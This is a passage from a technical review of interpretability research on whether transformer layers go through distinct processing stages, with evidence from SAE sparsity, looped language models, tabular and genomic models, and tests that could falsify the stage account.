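The two Gemma results aren't independent, because both use Gemma Scope SAEs. The early break may even come from the settings of these SAEs. In the set that Balagansky and colleagues matched, sparsity is uneven up to layer 4 and nearly constant for the next few layers. Each latent's origin depends on a comparison with the previous layer, so layer 6 is the first for which both residual stream SAEs have this even sparsity. The second part also begins at layer 6, which would fit this explanation if Laptev and colleagues used the same SAEs.

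Uneven sparsity can't explain the change after layer 10 in the same way, though the quality of the descriptions might. The Llama result is the most useful here because it comes from another model and from SAEs trained with TopK, which suggests that the early break isn't only an effect of uneven sparsity. But Laptev and colleagues describe the partition as approximate and say that other architectures and sizes still need testing.

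### Models that repeat their layers

Looped language models run the same layers several times before they predict a token, so researchers can use them to test whether a stage depends on depth or on particular weights. If depth were decisive, the first loop would do the early stages and the last loop the late ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) measured mixing, linear probe accuracy and logit lens accuracy in four looped models, and found that each loop usually goes through the stages again.

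The most informative cases are Ouro 1.4B and Parcae 770M, which had loops from the start of training. In each loop, Ouro's mixing resembles that of the Llama models, and Parcae's resembles that of a matching model without loops. In Ouro's later loops, the accuracy of the logit lens falls and then rises again, apparently because the early layers convert the stream back out of the form that the output matrix needs. A Llama model that researchers gave loops after its original training kept its original stages, which is less surprising.

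Some of this repetition is unavoidable. In every model except Ouro, the residual stream settles into a fixed cycle, and Blayney and colleagues prove that the attention patterns must then settle too. But their proof doesn't imply that each cycle must resemble an ordinary model.

Without a fixed cycle, the stages can drift, as Ouro's do when it runs more loops than in training. Blayney and colleagues reproduced this drift in small versions of Parcae trained with at most 16 loops. In these models, a number ρ controls how much of the stream carries over to the next loop. The stages stayed the same for up to 128 loops with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 they drifted and the predictions got worse.

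Huginn-0125 is an exception. Its mixing doesn't resemble that of any known standard model, so the usual mixing stages aren't necessary for a working language model. It also normalises the stream itself at every layer, which Blayney and colleagues think prevents massive activations. The looped models show no consistent compression, but in most of them the probes still do best in the middle of a loop and the logit lens improves towards its end, so this order doesn't seem to require low matrix entropy.

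### Models for tables and genomes

The stages shift position in tabular models. Balef and colleagues rename three of the four, so their list is latent mapping, feature engineering and labeling, prediction ensembling, and prediction calibration. Latent mapping is weaker in the two models that process their input more thoroughly before the first layer, which supports the idea that the earliest layers finish the input encoder's work. Prediction ensembling is clear in only two of the six models.

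The last layer matters less in tabular models than in language models, at least in classification. It does matter in regression for the TabPFN models, whose decoder has to distinguish up to 5,000 possible outputs. Sharpening may therefore depend on the number of possible outputs, and a language model has tens of thousands.

The tabular model with a single looped layer is harder to reconcile with stages. It nearly matched a six-layer model, so the task evidently doesn't need specialised layers. The looped layer could still do different work on each pass, because the residual stream changes between passes.

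*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a shift from mixing to compression at layer 11 of Evo, a model of DNA. Evo's representations were most useful for other tasks at layer 10, just before compression fully set in. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that language models' representations work best for such tasks during compression, so the link between compression and useful representations may not be general.

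### What would count against stages?

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that individual tokens may follow other paths. Averages can hide such differences. If each token's prediction formed abruptly, but at a different layer for each token, the average would decline smoothly even though no single token did. Some of the signatures vary with the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts with strong and weak sinks and found nearly the same mixing in the early layers, but different sink strength in the middle and last layers.

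Each stage also has its own signatures, apparently chosen with knowledge of the results, and no single measure sorts the layers into four groups. The 16 models are fairly old and small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied models with up to 120 billion, but they tested a different set of stages. Newer designs may behave differently. Even without loops, Parcae's stages differ from those of older language models, a difference that Blayney and colleagues attribute to changes in its architecture.

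A stricter test would fix the boundaries before examining new models. If the stages are distinct, swapping two neighbouring layers across a boundary should do more damage than swapping two within a stage. Lad and colleagues report no such increase in damage around the midpoint, which is evidence against a sharp boundary there.

Other results would count against particular stages. If a tuned lens improved steadily from the first layer, there would be little reason to separate feature engineering from prediction. If entropy fell just as much at the end without the suppression neurons, those neurons couldn't be what sharpens the prediction. If the signatures often appeared in a different order for individual tokens, the four stages would describe only averages.
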